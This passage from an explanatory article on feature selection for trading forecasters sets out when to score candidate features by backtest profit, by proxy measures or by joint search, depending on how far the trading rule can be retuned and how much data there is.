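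It also doesn't show how good the forecaster is. As Kvasiuk and colleagues point out, a rise in profit could come from the forecast, the trading code or both. Scoring the winning features with the predictive measures would partly show which. A researcher could also test all four combinations of old and new features with old and new trading rules, retuning the constants each time. If the new features raise profit only with the new rule, they may be of little use in another system.

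### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on what the owner can change, how long an evaluation takes and how much data there is:

1. **If nothing in the rule can change**, score candidates by profit under the installed rule. With only a year or so of data, profit may be too noisy to separate similar candidates, so use a proxy to make a shortlist first.
2. **If the constants can change**, calibrate the forecasts on training data. Then time one backtest and multiply by the number of candidates and tuning trials. If the total is affordable and there are several years of data, retune for every candidate, using separate periods for tuning and scoring.
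3. **If full retuning is too slow or the data are too short**, search on a proxy that suits the rule and keep a varied shortlist. Retune the old forecaster and each finalist with the same number of trials, then compare their profit and risk. The Bitcoin feature search fits this case, with five-second evaluations and one year of validation data, although its authors retuned only one finalist.
4. **If several rules will use the forecasts**, score the candidates under a sample of those rules and give the most likely ones more weight.
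5. **If the rule's logic can change as well**, try a joint search, provided there is enough data to keep a long test period out of it. With less data, choose the features first and then improve the rule around them.
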